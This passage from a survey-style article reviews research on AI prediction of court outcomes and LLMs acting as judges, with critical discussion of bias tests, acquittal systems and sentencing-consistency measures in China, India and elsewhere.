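| Chinese, Llama | 60.4% → 40.4% | 2.5% → 18.6% |
| Chinese, Gemma | 57.5% → 26.4% | 1.1% → 9.3% |
| Korean, Qwen | 84.5% → 16.7% | 10.0% → 31.3% |
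| Korean, Llama | 36.7% → 46.4% | 45.1% → 19.1% |
| Korean, Gemma | 90.2% → 29.9% | 1.2% → 36.1% |

In five of the six rows, the system acquitted more innocent defendants and more guilty ones. With Llama on the Korean cases, it acquitted fewer of both. Commercial models gained less from the system on those cases. Wrongful guilty predictions fell from 59.7 to 58.5 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and from 76.8 to 62.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

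The lawyer also accounts for only part of the improvement. With Qwen on the CAIL2018 cases, the full system without its lawyer already had a rate of 27.9 percent. But the lawyer's one-sided role matters, because replacing the lawyer with a neutral critic raised the rate to 55.7 percent.

Police investigators rated the lawyer's arguments in 50 Korean cases at 4.42 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.87 for those of a rival system. However, the verdicts did not always follow from the reasoning. Qwen wrongly acquitted 404 guilty Korean defendants, 370 of them at the first question. For about 68 percent of those 370, Qwen wrote that the conduct was a crime but then answered "no", a failure of faithfulness that is visible in the output.

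The share of the extra acquittals that are mistaken depends on how many defendants are innocent. Suppose 10,000 people stand trial in China and 10 are innocent, in line with the recorded acquittal rate. If Qwen performed as it did on the CAIL2018 cases, the simpler method would convict about five of the 10, and OBJECTION about one. But OBJECTION would also acquit about 3,390 of the other defendants, compared with 393 for the simpler method. Jeong and Lee defend favoring acquittal by arguing that a court can correct a false acquittal but not a false conviction. Still, a judge who received about 3,400 warnings to find nine innocent people would soon start ignoring them. Some of the 3,390 may also be innocent, because the recorded acquittal rate leaves out innocent people whom the court convicted.

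### What prosecutors' files add

Lu and colleagues avoid invented cases by predicting prosecutors' decisions instead of judgments. They collected 4,630 decisions from 2014 to March 2026, covering 190 charges. Each decision has one of four outcomes: the prosecutor brings charges, or drops the case because the evidence is insufficient, because the suspect is not guilty in law, or because the suspect is guilty but doesn't need punishment.

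Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.72 on the four outcomes, compared with 0.84 on the more than 200 charges in CAIL2018. Across seven models, the average F1 was about 0.90 for prosecution, 0.59 for insufficient evidence, 0.42 for "not guilty" and 0.39 for "guilty but unpunished". The "guilty but unpunished" outcome depends on what a prosecutor thinks an offender deserves, so some errors may reflect differences between prosecutors.

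The researchers also tried rewarding a small model for correct answers while raising the share of insufficient-evidence cases in its training data to 55 percent. The model then found 91 percent of such cases in the test, up from 24 percent, but only 8 percent of the cases it labeled this way belonged in the category, down from 64 percent. It had learned to give the answer more often without learning to recognize weak evidence. Similarly, when Jeong and Lee added their lawyer to the model trained on rewritten cases, the model acquitted about 99 percent of guilty Chinese defendants.

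These prosecutors' decisions are still a selected and edited sample. Prosecutors publish decisions to drop a case far less often than decisions to charge, and legal experts added details where the stated facts were not enough to support the outcome.

### Judgments missing from the database

Other cases do end in a judgment but never appear online, or later disappear. Since 2014, Chinese courts have had to upload their decisions to China Judgments Online, which held more than 166 million by July 2026. Wu and Yang find in *Missing Cases in China's Courts* that courts vary enormously in how many decisions they upload. Liebman, Roberts and colleagues had already found missing data when they studied about 1.06 million documents from Henan province for *Mass Digitization of Chinese Court Decisions*.

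Courts have also removed decisions after publishing them. In *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023) used their own copy of 42 million cases published between 2014 and 2018 to examine the deletion of criminal cases. New uploads later fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to 10.4 million in 2022 and 5.1 million in 2023, according to Supreme People's Court figures reported in the South China Morning Post's *China's top court pledges more transparency after sharp drop in judgments*.

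CAIL2018 predates this decline, but uneven uploading still affects it. If a court publishes judgments in routine theft cases but withholds those in disputed ones, a model will look more accurate than it is, because the hard cases are missing from both the training and test data. The problem is larger in datasets built from recent judgments.

Some courts had also begun hiding judges' names and case numbers. After a public backlash, the Supreme People's Court ordered them to stop, as Caixin Global reported in *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026). Researchers need the names to tell whether a difference between two courts comes from the region or from a few judges.

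### Giving simulated judges the same case

A model's habit of copying the courts it learned from can also be useful for studying them. The ideal way to test whether provinces sentence alike would be to give judges from each of them the same files. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Equality before the Law*, did this with simulated judges. Their Legal Inconsistency Coefficient works as follows:

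1. Divide the cases into K groups of equal size, for example by region, and train a separate model on each to predict prison terms.
2. Give every model the same case, and rescale each predicted term f to F = (f − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the actual terms in the test group.
3. Take the standard deviation of the K rescaled predictions, S = √((1/K) Σ (Fᵢ − F̄)²), where F̄ is their average.
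4. Average S over all test cases.

Suppose two simulated judges predict 6 and 9 months for the theft of a phone, and σ is 10 months. The rescaled predictions are 0.3 apart and each is 0.15 from their average, so S is 0.15.

To check the method, the researchers altered the sentences in artificial groups by known amounts. The coefficient rose with the size of the alterations, with a correlation of at least 0.94. It was above zero even when the groups' sentences were identical, because the models make mistakes. The researchers then applied the method to CAIL2018 cases.

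| Crime | Seven regions | Seven random groups from one region | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 | 0.216 |
| Drug trafficking | 0.487 | 0.304 | 0.182 |
| Traffic offenses | 0.553 | 0.127 | 0.251 |
| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 | 0.220 |
| Picking quarrels and provoking trouble | 0.698 | 0.145 | 0.351 |

The middle column shows how much the simulated judges diverge when region is not a factor. Region seems to matter a lot for traffic offenses and for "picking quarrels", a vaguely defined public-order crime. For fraud, most of the divergence remains without region as a factor. Regional inconsistency barely changed between 2013–2015 and 2016–2018.

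Wang and colleagues conclude that inconsistency by gender is much smaller than inconsistency by region. Part of that gap comes from the formula, because the gender comparison uses two simulated judges and the regional one uses seven. If the judges differed only by random, normally distributed errors, two judges would produce a coefficient about 36 percent lower than seven would. The reported gender figures are 40 to 63 percent lower than the regional ones across nine crimes, so there is probably a real difference, but a smaller one than reported. The coefficient also can't show whether women receive longer or shorter sentences. A counterfactual test can show this, and the JudiFair audit applies one to LLMs with Chinese cases.

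The researchers also found that courts generally sentence serious crimes more consistently, and suggest that judges may take more care over them. Another possible explanation is the rescaling. Sentences for minor crimes vary little, so σ is small and the same disagreement raises the coefficient more. A three-month disagreement adds 0.15 when σ is 10 months and 0.5 when σ is 3 months.

The method also cannot separate the causes of a regional difference, among which Wang and colleagues list economic conditions, education, individual courts and judges, and public opinion. Some variation is lawful, since provinces may set their own thresholds, within national limits, for when the value of stolen goods counts as large. Courts in different regions may also describe the same theft differently, and the wording could affect the output of a simulated judge from another region.

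The choice of model also makes a large difference. When the simulated judges shared the part of the network that reads the facts, the coefficient for theft fell from 0.376 to 0.056 and the average error fell from 6.7 to 5.2 months, although the courts' sentences were the same. The result is therefore better evidence that regions differ than of how much they differ. It also shows that a developer could easily build one national model that gives similar answers everywhere.

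### Tools for Chinese judges

Chinese courts have built tools to promote this kind of consistency. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court in 2020 requires judges to search for similar earlier cases in some situations, such as when no clear rule covers the point. The court's December 2022 opinions on AI endorse software that recommends similar cases, helps draft documents, and warns when a ruling departs from the norm. In 2024, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced an LLM-based system that assists judges from case filing to the draft judgment.

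The 2022 opinions bar all of these tools from deciding a case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Their output may serve only as a reference, the judge remains responsible for the decision, and users may decline to use them or stop at any time.

The evidence on effects is much weaker than the evidence from the American bail trials. In 2022, the head of the Supreme People's Court's information center reported that its digital systems had cut judges' workload by more than a third. That figure covers far more than AI, comes from the institution that runs the systems, and measures time rather than the quality of decisions. Researchers could calculate the Legal Inconsistency Coefficient for the years before and after a court adopted a warning tool. But uploads fell by almost three quarters between 2020 and 2023, so a change in the coefficient might only mean that the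 court had published different cases.

There is a strong case for more consistent sentencing. Wang and colleagues describe two people who each stole a phone worth 4,000 yuan in different regions. One received six months in prison and a fine of 1,000 yuan, the other nine months and a fine of 4,000 yuan. A warning that the sentence was unusual might have led one of the judges to reconsider, but which one depends on the cases used to set the norm. If the tool compares a sentence only with others from the same province, harsh local practice goes unchallenged. Using national data would reveal that practice but still treat the national average as correct. Judges who follow the warnings also produce the data for later years, so the norm can grow stronger without anyone having justified it.

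Acquittals are the most serious problem. If a tool compared verdicts as well as sentences with past practice, nearly every acquittal would trigger a warning, while a conviction on weak evidence would not. Judges could still ignore the warning under the 2022 opinions, but only those who acquitted would have a departure from past practice to explain. Courts could avoid this by restricting the warnings to sentence length after a conviction.

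## Appeal and bail prediction in India

More than 51 million cases were pending in India's courts in March 2025 (Nair and Anish, *Vichara*, 2026). Indian researchers mostly present judgment prediction as a way to help judges with this backlog. They rely heavily on two datasets, one of Supreme Court appeals in English and one of district court documents in Hindi.

### Predicting Supreme Court appeals

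Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021) built the Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC), described in *ILDC for CJPE*, from 34,816 Supreme Court cases dating from 1947 to April 2020. They labeled each case accepted or rejected, counting a case with several appeals as accepted if any of them succeeded. They deleted the closing passages that state the decision. They also removed the names of judges and parties, because legal experts told them that a judge's identity can be a strong clue to the outcome.

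The text still included the court's reasoning, which reveals even more about the outcome than the court-written facts that Medvedeva and McBride criticized in the Strasbourg research. Models limited to 512 word pieces did best when given the last 512, where the court usually explains its decision.

The best model split each case into overlapping chunks and used XLNet, a language model similar to BERT, to turn each chunk into a list of numbers. A second network then processed these lists in order. The model was right in 78 percent of 1,517 test cases, about half of which were successful appeals. A law professor's team of five legal experts predicted the outcomes of 56 of these cases from the same kind of text, with an average accuracy of 94 percent. The experts also made mistakes, including in a case where one sentence seems to say that the court accepted the appeal but refers to an earlier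 appeal that the court was being asked to review.

The experts also marked the sentences that justified their predictions. To find the sentences that supported the model's predictions, Malik and colleagues used occlusion twice. They hid one chunk at a time to see which chunks supported the prediction, then hid single sentences within those chunks and kept about the top 40 percent.

ROUGE-L, one of several measures used to compare the selections, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Identical texts score 1. Pairs of experts scored between 0.61 and 0.87, averaging 0.69, while the model scored between 0.41 and 0.44 against the experts. The model therefore differed from the experts more than they differed from one another. Part of the gap may come from the 40 percent rule, which selects a fixed share of each chunk regardless of how many sentences matter.

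The experts agreed much more on outcomes than on reasons. Three of them marked a full set of reasons, including procedural points such as whether a lower court had jurisdiction. The other two often marked only the minimum needed to reach the result.

### Bail decisions in Uttar Pradesh

Kapoor, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) built the Hindi Legal Documents Corpus (HLDC) from 912,568 district court documents in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. Almost a third of the documents concern bail, and the researchers kept the 176,849 of these that their software could divide into sections correctly. Their models used the facts and both sides' arguments, but not the judge's summary, to predict whether the judge granted bail.

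Kapoor and colleagues tested the models on cases from all districts and then, with new training data, on cases from 17 districts that the models had not seen. The table shows accuracy. IndicBERT is a language model trained on 12 Indian languages.

| Model | All districts | Unseen districts |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting "granted" | 62% | 64% |
| IndicBERT, first 512 word pieces | 73% | 65% |
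| IndicBERT, last 512 word pieces | 78% | 62% |
| IndicBERT, automatically selected sentences | 82% | 76% |
| Model also trained to find important sentences | 80% | 78% |

The second IndicBERT model did worse in unseen districts than a program that always predicts "granted". Kapoor and colleagues suspect regional vocabulary is the cause. For example, *gaushiya*, a word for cows and related animals, appears mostly in the northwest of the state. Such words could also act as a proxy for the district, even though the researchers removed place names. *Convolutional Neural Networks can achieve binary bail judgement classification* (2023) reports 93 percent accuracy, but on data from only 20 districts.

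### Swapping Hindu and Muslim names

Indian names often indicate a person's religion, so researchers can test for religious bias by changing them. Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, did this with a random sample of 10,000 bail cases from the Hindi corpus. Their model was much simpler than Kapoor and colleagues':

1. A program grouped words that tend to occur together into 85 topics and matched each case to its two closest topics.
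2. The researchers reduced each case to seven features. Five were keywords from the two topics, and two were crime categories, such as theft or murder, that a language model had chosen from the keywords.
3. A decision tree learned to predict from these features whether the judge granted bail.

They then selected cases whose keywords included a recognizably Hindu or Muslim name, such as Kishore or Salim. They replaced each name with one from the other group, kept the other six features the same, and measured the change in the predicted probability that the judge would refuse bail.

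| Crime | Gap between Hindu and Muslim names |
|---|---|
| Theft | 0.48 |
| Dowry | 0.38 |
| Murder | 0.071 |
| Drugs | 0.054 |
| Overall | 0.237 |

This is a counterfactual test because only the name changes, though Girhepuje and colleagues describe it as a test of demographic parity. The overall gap of 0.237, or almost 24 percentage points, is very large for a detail that should be irrelevant.

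The researchers also counted how often different names reversed a prediction, because the figures don't show which group the model favored. In 11 murder cases where the tree had predicted refusal, Hindu names changed the prediction to "granted" 69 times in total and Muslim names 53 times. In three dowry cases where it had predicted "granted", Hindu names changed the prediction to "refused" 22 times and Muslim names 13 times. The researchers concluded that the model favored Hindus in murder cases and was biased against them in dowry cases.

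Hindu names reversed more predictions in both tests, and each test could record changes in only one direction. The same pattern could appear without any bias if the researchers tried more Hindu names, and the paper does not give the number of names tried from each group.

The model's design also limits what the test can show. A name is one of only seven features, whereas the original facts and arguments average 345 words, so a model that reads the whole text might give the name far less weight. The name may not be the applicant's, since it could belong to a victim or come from other cases on the same topic. The researchers do not report the tree's accuracy, so it may have predicted bail decisions poorly.

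Judges granted bail in about 62 percent of the cases in Kapoor and colleagues' corpus, but in only 36 percent of this sample. Chance cannot explain such a difference in a random sample of 10,000. The two figures add up to almost 100 percent, so someone may have reversed the labels. If so, the gaps would be the same size, but the conclusions about which group the model favored would be backwards. Kapoor and colleagues had replaced names with a tag, so the names in the test were either ones they had missed or came from another version of the data.

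The study is good evidence that a bail model can depend heavily on a name, but weak evidence about how much a more capable model would depend on one. Girhepuje and colleagues say the study does not show bias in India's courts. They suggest the model may have learned more about Hindus because most people in Uttar Pradesh are Hindu.

### Comparing the model with the judges

A much larger study, *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023), tested whether defendants did better before judges of their own religion or gender. It used more than 5 million criminal case records from 2010 to 2018 and inferred the religion and gender of judges and defendants from their names. Cases reached judges nearly at random, which made this test possible.

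On average, judges did not favor defendants who shared their religion or gender. The estimates were close to zero and precise enough to rule out a large effect. The 2023 version reports two exceptions: a small religious bias during Ramadan and a bias toward defendants who shared a rare last name with the judge. The abstract of a later version emphasizes that the effects of shared religion and gender were close to zero even where identity might matter most.

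These results are compatible with Girhepuje and colleagues', because the two studies measure different things. In-group bias is the gap in acquittal rates between Hindu and Muslim defendants before Hindu judges, minus the same gap before Muslim judges. Suppose Hindu judges acquit 60 percent of Hindus and 50 percent of similar Muslims, and Muslim judges acquit at the same rates. The in-group bias is zero because both gaps are 10 points, but judges of both religions treat Muslims more harshly. A model trained on these decisions would learn the 10-point gap.

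A model can also learn a gap between religious groups when no judge considers religion. Suppose judges in one district grant bail to 70 percent of applicants and judges in another to 50 percent, whatever the applicant's religion. Each district has 1,000 applicants, including 100 Muslims in the first and 400 in the second.

| | Hindu applicants | Muslim applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Granted in the first district | 630 of 900 | 70 of 100 |
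| Granted in the second district | 300 of 600 | 200 of 400 |
| Granted overall | 930 of 1,500 (62%) | 270 of 500 (54%) |

A model given the applicant's name but not the district will predict a lower chance of success for Muslims. Changing a Hindu name to a Muslim one lowers its prediction by 8 percentage points. If judges in the first district followed the model, they would start treating Muslims worse than Hindus. In this example, adding the district as an input would remove the gap.

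The type of offense can have the same effect. In one of Girhepuje and colleagues' example cases, the keywords include "Mohammad", "cow slaughter" and "animals", and the label is "bail denied". If judges often refuse bail in such cases, a model may associate the name with refusal and apply that association to a theft case. Similarly, if Muslim applicants had less experienced lawyers on average, a model that couldn't assess the quality of the arguments might link the weaker results to the applicants' names.

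Neither study shows which of these explanations is right. A better test would swap names in the input to a model that also uses the offense, the district and the applicant's record. The dataset in *IBPS* (2025) could help, because it covers more than 150,000 High Court bail cases and includes the relevant statutes, criminal history and time in custody.

### Language models that write reasons

More recent Indian research asks LLMs to predict the outcome and explain it. *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (Nigam, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) presents PredEx, a dataset of 15,222 Supreme Court and High Court cases in which law students marked the court's reasons. RoBERTa, a trained model similar to BERT, predicted 78 percent of the test outcomes correctly. The LLMs that had to predict and explain were right only 50 to 52 percent of the time, about as often as a coin toss, on a test set where half the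 appeals had succeeded.

These cases still included the court's reasoning. To make the task more realistic, *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) limited the input from ILDC cases to facts, statutes and precedents. *NyayaRAG* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of input using Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM. The table gives results for cases with a single outcome.

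| Input | Accuracy | Experts' rating of the reasons (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 51% | 4.5 |
| Facts, statutes and precedents | 51% | 3.9 |
| Summary of the judgment | 62% | 5.2 |
| Summary of the judgment and statutes | 67% | 5.5 |

The instructions were to include the court's ruling and conclusion in the summaries, so the two best results do not measure forecasting. Even the second row's result relied on information unavailable before the decision, because the statutes and precedents were those the judge had found relevant and cited in the judgment.

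The small model may partly explain the poor results from facts alone. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) found that leading LLMs consistently passed India's multiple-choice legal exams, but none beat the top human candidate on long written answers. Testing a stronger model on the same facts would help show whether the model or the input caused the poor results.

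Nair and Anish's system, Vichara, scored higher, with a macro-F1 of 0.82 on PredEx and 0.80 on the 56 ILDC cases that the experts marked. It uses an LLM to find the deciding court's rulings on individual points, summarizes them, and compares the summary with what the appellant wanted. This could help someone understand a long judgment, but because the system needs those rulings, it can't forecast a pending appeal.

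### How researchers scored the reasons

These studies scored the generated reasons in three main ways. Some measures, such as ROUGE-L, count the words shared with a reference explanation, and others compare the meaning of the two texts. Legal experts or another LLM also rated the reasons for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. In Nair and Anish's study, three practicing advocates rated how clear and useful the explanation was and how well it connected the facts to the predicted outcome.

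These evaluations all test plausibility, or similarity to the court's own reasons, rather than faithfulness. Their scores also conflict. On PredEx, further training raised the ROUGE-L score of Llama 2's explanations from 0.21 to 0.44, but experts' average rating fell from 3.06 to 2.84 out of 5. The version experts rated higher predicted only 50 percent of the outcomes correctly. A model can also raise its overlap score by copying the court's reasoning from the input.

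Work from 2026 focuses more on whether the reasons given for a prediction are legally sound. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) criticizes earlier Indian systems for not checking whether their reasoning can be traced to real precedents, and adds such a check. *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, 2026) provides 7,450 expert explanations of which statutes apply in 1,623 documents, and scores models' explanations for coherence and legal validity. These checks can catch an invented precedent or a bad argument, but a real precedent cited in an explanation may still have had no effect on the prediction.

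The occlusion method that Malik and colleagues used in 2021 was closer to a test of faithfulness, and researchers could adapt it to generated reasons. If an LLM's stated reason for refusing bail is the applicant's criminal record, researchers can delete the record and run the model again. They can also swap the applicant's name. Suppose the model recommends bail for Kishore but refuses it for Salim on the same facts, and its stated reason is the seriousness of the offense. An expert who saw only Salim's case might still give that explanation the highest score.

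## Large language models tested as judges

In the Indian studies, LLMs predicted what a court had decided. Other researchers tell an LLM that it is the judge, give it the case, and study its ruling. Earlier predictors had to learn from thousands of labeled decisions from one court. An LLM can write a ruling with reasons without such court-specific training, and its training text includes news reports, novels and online arguments as well as judgments.

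The source of a bias is harder to trace in an LLM than in a predictor trained on a court's past decisions. The predictor usually takes its biases from those decisions, where researchers can look for them, but an LLM may also pick them up from text unrelated to courts. Most studies of LLMs therefore use counterfactual tests, which don't need a record of past decisions.

American judges already use large language models. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports surveys in which most federal judges said they use AI tools in some way. It also notes that the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI system for resolving disputes outside court.

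### One judgment in 161 versions

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, built the largest of these tests, JudiFair, from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They chose 65 factors that should not affect sentencing. These factors have 161 possible values in total, and the researchers made one version of each judgment for each value, giving 177,100 texts. Some factors describe the defendant or victim, such as sex, ethnicity or wealth. Others concern the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers changed only the sentence that stated the factor. They also left out crimes for which the law makes a factor relevant, such as bribery, where the defendant's occupation matters.

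Sixteen models then proposed sentences. The main results cover 15 of them at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. Hu and colleagues used three measures:

- Inconsistency is the share of judgments in which the proposed sentence changes when the factor changes.
- Bias is a systematic change in one direction.
- Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for some values of a factor than for others.

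They measured bias with a regression for each factor. For a factor with two values, it is

ln(sentence + 1) = γ + α × treated + β(case) + ε.

Suppose the factor is the defendant's sex, and a model proposes 24 months for a male thief and 22 months for a female thief in otherwise identical texts. "Treated" is 0 for the man and 1 for the woman. The term β(case) accounts for everything the two versions share, such as the value of the stolen goods. The remaining difference is ln(22 + 1) − ln(24 + 1) = −0.083, or a sentence about 8 percent shorter for the woman. The coefficient α is the average of these differences over all cases. If women received longer sentences in half the cases and equally shorter ones in the other half, α would be zero, and the model would be inconsistent but not biased.

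One value of each factor serves as the reference, which leaves 96 comparisons per model. With a 5 percent threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about five significant results. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that chance would produce at least as many as they found. Fourteen of the 15 models had more significant biases than chance could plausibly explain, and 14 had significant imbalanced inaccuracy.

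The defendant's wealth affected sentences in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age mattered in only one. The models' biases tended to be in the same direction as those researchers had already found in human courts. Women generally received shorter sentences, and people registered as rural residents received longer ones. Sexual orientation may also have influenced some models. Chinese judgments rarely mention it, so any such bias probably comes from other training text.

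The proposed sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average, and the average error was 219 percent of the real sentence. An underestimate can't exceed 100 percent, so many of the proposed sentences must have been far too long. For example, proposing 19 months where the court gave six is an error of 217 percent.

More accurate models showed more biases. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model that learns the patterns in real court decisions also learns the courts' biases.

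### How much of this is noise?

The average inconsistency was between 15 and 18 percent, but this figure is hard to interpret because it combines changes caused by the factor with random ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM can give different answers to exactly the same text, even at temperature 0. A useful baseline would be how often the sentence changes when a model reads the same version twice. If that were 14 percent of the time, the factors would explain very little of the inconsistency. The bias measure is less affected because random changes in both directions tend to cancel out.

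The count of significant biases has a different weakness, because the formula treats the 96 comparisons as independent. They use many of the same judgments, and related factors may affect a model in similar ways. *JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found 27 to 30 biased factors in each of three models. If the comparisons fell into ten groups that always gave the same result, 30 significant results would amount to three groups out of ten, which chance would produce about 1 percent of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation even under this extreme assumption, but the published probabilities are too small.

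Imbalanced inaccuracy adds less to the bias measure than it appears to. The court sentenced only the real defendant, so there is no correct sentence for a version with a changed sex or income. The test compares every version with the same recorded sentence. If the court gave six months and a model proposes 12 for a man and 10 for a woman, the errors are six and four months. The two-month difference between the errors equals the difference between the proposed sentences, which is the bias. Since the models were often too harsh, the two measures must frequently give the same result.

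The link between accuracy and bias may also be partly statistical. A more consistent model gives more precise estimates, so a bias of the same size is more likely to be statistically significant. Hu and colleagues found fewer significant biases in less consistent models, and they warn that randomness can hide bias. If accurate models are also more consistent, they could appear more biased without being so. The number of significant biases also doesn't measure how large they are.

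JustEva, a free toolkit from the same research group, lets anyone run these tests on another model without writing code. Testing more models would be useful because most of the original 16 were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering. The one DeepSeek reasoning model in the study was not significantly fairer, and newer models were no less biased than older ones. Researchers have mostly used other tests on more recent models.

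### Dialect, names and the order of evidence

In an influential early study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for bias that an obvious label such as "Black" would not trigger. They gave models a text supposedly written by a defendant, in either African American English or standard American English. The models convicted 68.7 percent of the speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of the others. In an imaginary murder case, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 percent of the speakers of African American English and 22.8 percent of the others. The models received no other evidence, so these results measure associations with a dialect rather than rulings on a case file. The models, which included GPT-4, are now old.

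Later tests of names have been more reassuring, though none concerns courts. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect after correction for multiple testing, although the method detected disparities the researchers had planted. The models almost always identified an obvious test as a test. When they compared candidates side by side, the advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect.

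JudiFair avoids the problem of list order by showing each version separately. Some of its versions may still look like tests, such as a theft judgment that mentions the defendant's sexual orientation for no reason. A model that detects this might not show a bias that would appear in ordinary use. Names and dialects also carry different information, so a model's output could change with a dialect but not with a name.

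Newer models remain sensitive to how a case is presented. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) changed the order of incriminating and exonerating evidence in simplified criminal cases. The order affected GPT-4o's judgments of guilt and, less strongly, GPT-5.2's. Careful instructions did not reliably remove the effect. Harvard Law School describes research in which Carissa Chen asked 16 commercial models 100 questions about the ordinary meaning of legal terms, using more than 800,000 queries. The answers changed over time, and also when she added an irrelevant remark about the color red.

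### A war crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compares a model with human judges, whereas the tests above compare a model with itself. It repeats an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn ran with 31 US federal judges and later with 91 law students.

The case comes from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes. Each participant read a real precedent that either required this proof, which supported reversing the conviction, or did not require it. Each also read about one of two invented defendants, whose differences were legally irrelevant. Ante Horvat, a Croat, regretted the war's violence and worked for reconciliation afterwards. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, mocked the tribunal.

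Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times in each of the four conditions. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. These rates are calculated from the differences and regression results that Posner and Saran report.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
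| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o follows precedent and ignores sympathy, like the students and unlike the judges. The claim about precedent needs qualifying, because although the precedent made a significant difference, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction 76 percent of the time when the precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran suspect that it leans toward upholding decisions because most real appeals fail. The precedent was also only persuasive, so even a strict judge could have departed from it.

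There were about eight judges per condition, and most of the sympathy effect among them comes from the few who read about Horvat and a precedent supporting conviction. GPT-4o's 100 runs show only how one model's answers vary on one case, so they are not equivalent to the decisions of 100 judges.

GPT-4o was hard to steer. When Posner and Saran told it to take sympathy into account, it often acknowledged the defendant Horvat's work for reconciliation and then dismissed it. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, who lets moral and practical concerns shape a ruling, it upheld his conviction every time and used those concerns to defend the existing law.

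Posner and Saran repeated the experiment on six other models. The results were closer to the students' in every case except GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model, responded to precedent and not to sympathy. But of eight runs in which models read the full documents, three showed a sympathy effect and one showed the reverse. They suggest that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because it read summaries of the longest documents. That explanation doesn't fit their design, because the details appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

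GPT-4o's paragraphs of reasons seemed about as clear and sophisticated as the judges'. Full judgments are harder for models to write. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. On the written judgment, GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100, Claude 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8. The judgments cited some provisions that do not exist.

### Which state's law applies?

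The second experiment involves a more technical question: which state's law a court should apply to a car accident. The plaintiff was seriously injured while the defendant was driving. Kansas limits damages for harm such as pain and suffering, but Nebraska does not. A court in Wyoming would follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while a court in South Dakota would use a flexible standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute.

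Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given this case to 61 federal judges, who reached the legally correct answer 52 percent of the time. GPT-5 reached it every time. Posner and Saran report that LLMs mostly followed the law in this experiment and ignored sympathy.

Posner and Saran caution against calling every departure from the law an error. A standard gives a judge some discretion, and even a clear rule can produce a result that lawmakers would not have wanted. On this view, judges who depart from a rule in such cases keep the law workable and acceptable to the public. They add that GPT-4o's resemblance to law students is a reason against using it as a judge, since few people would want students to replace judges.

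Discretion only partly explains the choice-of-law results. If it were the main cause, judges should have done much better under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard. They did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of their answers also contained plain factual or legal mistakes.

The comparison with students is weak too. Experienced judges may be better than students in most respects and still be wrong to let a defendant's remorse decide whether he committed a crime. Remorse might suggest that he never meant any harm, but none of the judges gave that reason. The sympathetic defendant, Horvat, was also a Croat and the unsympathetic one, Vuković, a Serb, so the judges may have been responding to nationality, and what looks like humane discretion could be prejudice.

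### Why the results differ from JudiFair's

An LLM can be nearly perfect on the choice of law and still be biased in sentencing, partly because a small bias is more likely to change a sentence. When the only options are Kansas and Nebraska law, a small bias rarely changes a clear result, but it can change a prison sentence by a month. JudiFair also averages over as many as 1,100 cases for each factor, so it can detect much smaller effects than 100 runs of one appeal can.

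The models and the irrelevant details also differ. GPT-5 is more capable than most of the models in JudiFair, and a defendant's remorse may affect a model differently than wealth or sex does. A fair comparison would require running GPT-5 on JudiFair's sentencing cases. Until someone does that, GPT-5's success on a question with a clear legal answer is weak evidence that it would be fair where the law allows a wide range of outcomes.

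### Dividing a child's time after divorce

Custody is such an area, because Czech judges must decide according to the child's best interests. *Gender Bias in LLMs* asked four models to divide the children's time between two divorcing parents, who were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. In each case, one parent had one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking, depression or violence toward the other parent. The researchers ran each combination 20 times and got 2,494 usable answers.

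The table shows the average share of time for the parent with the problem. The last column is the gap between Eve and Adam minus the gap between Parent2 and Parent1.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Gap linked to the names (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 32.8% | 31.8% | 5.0 |
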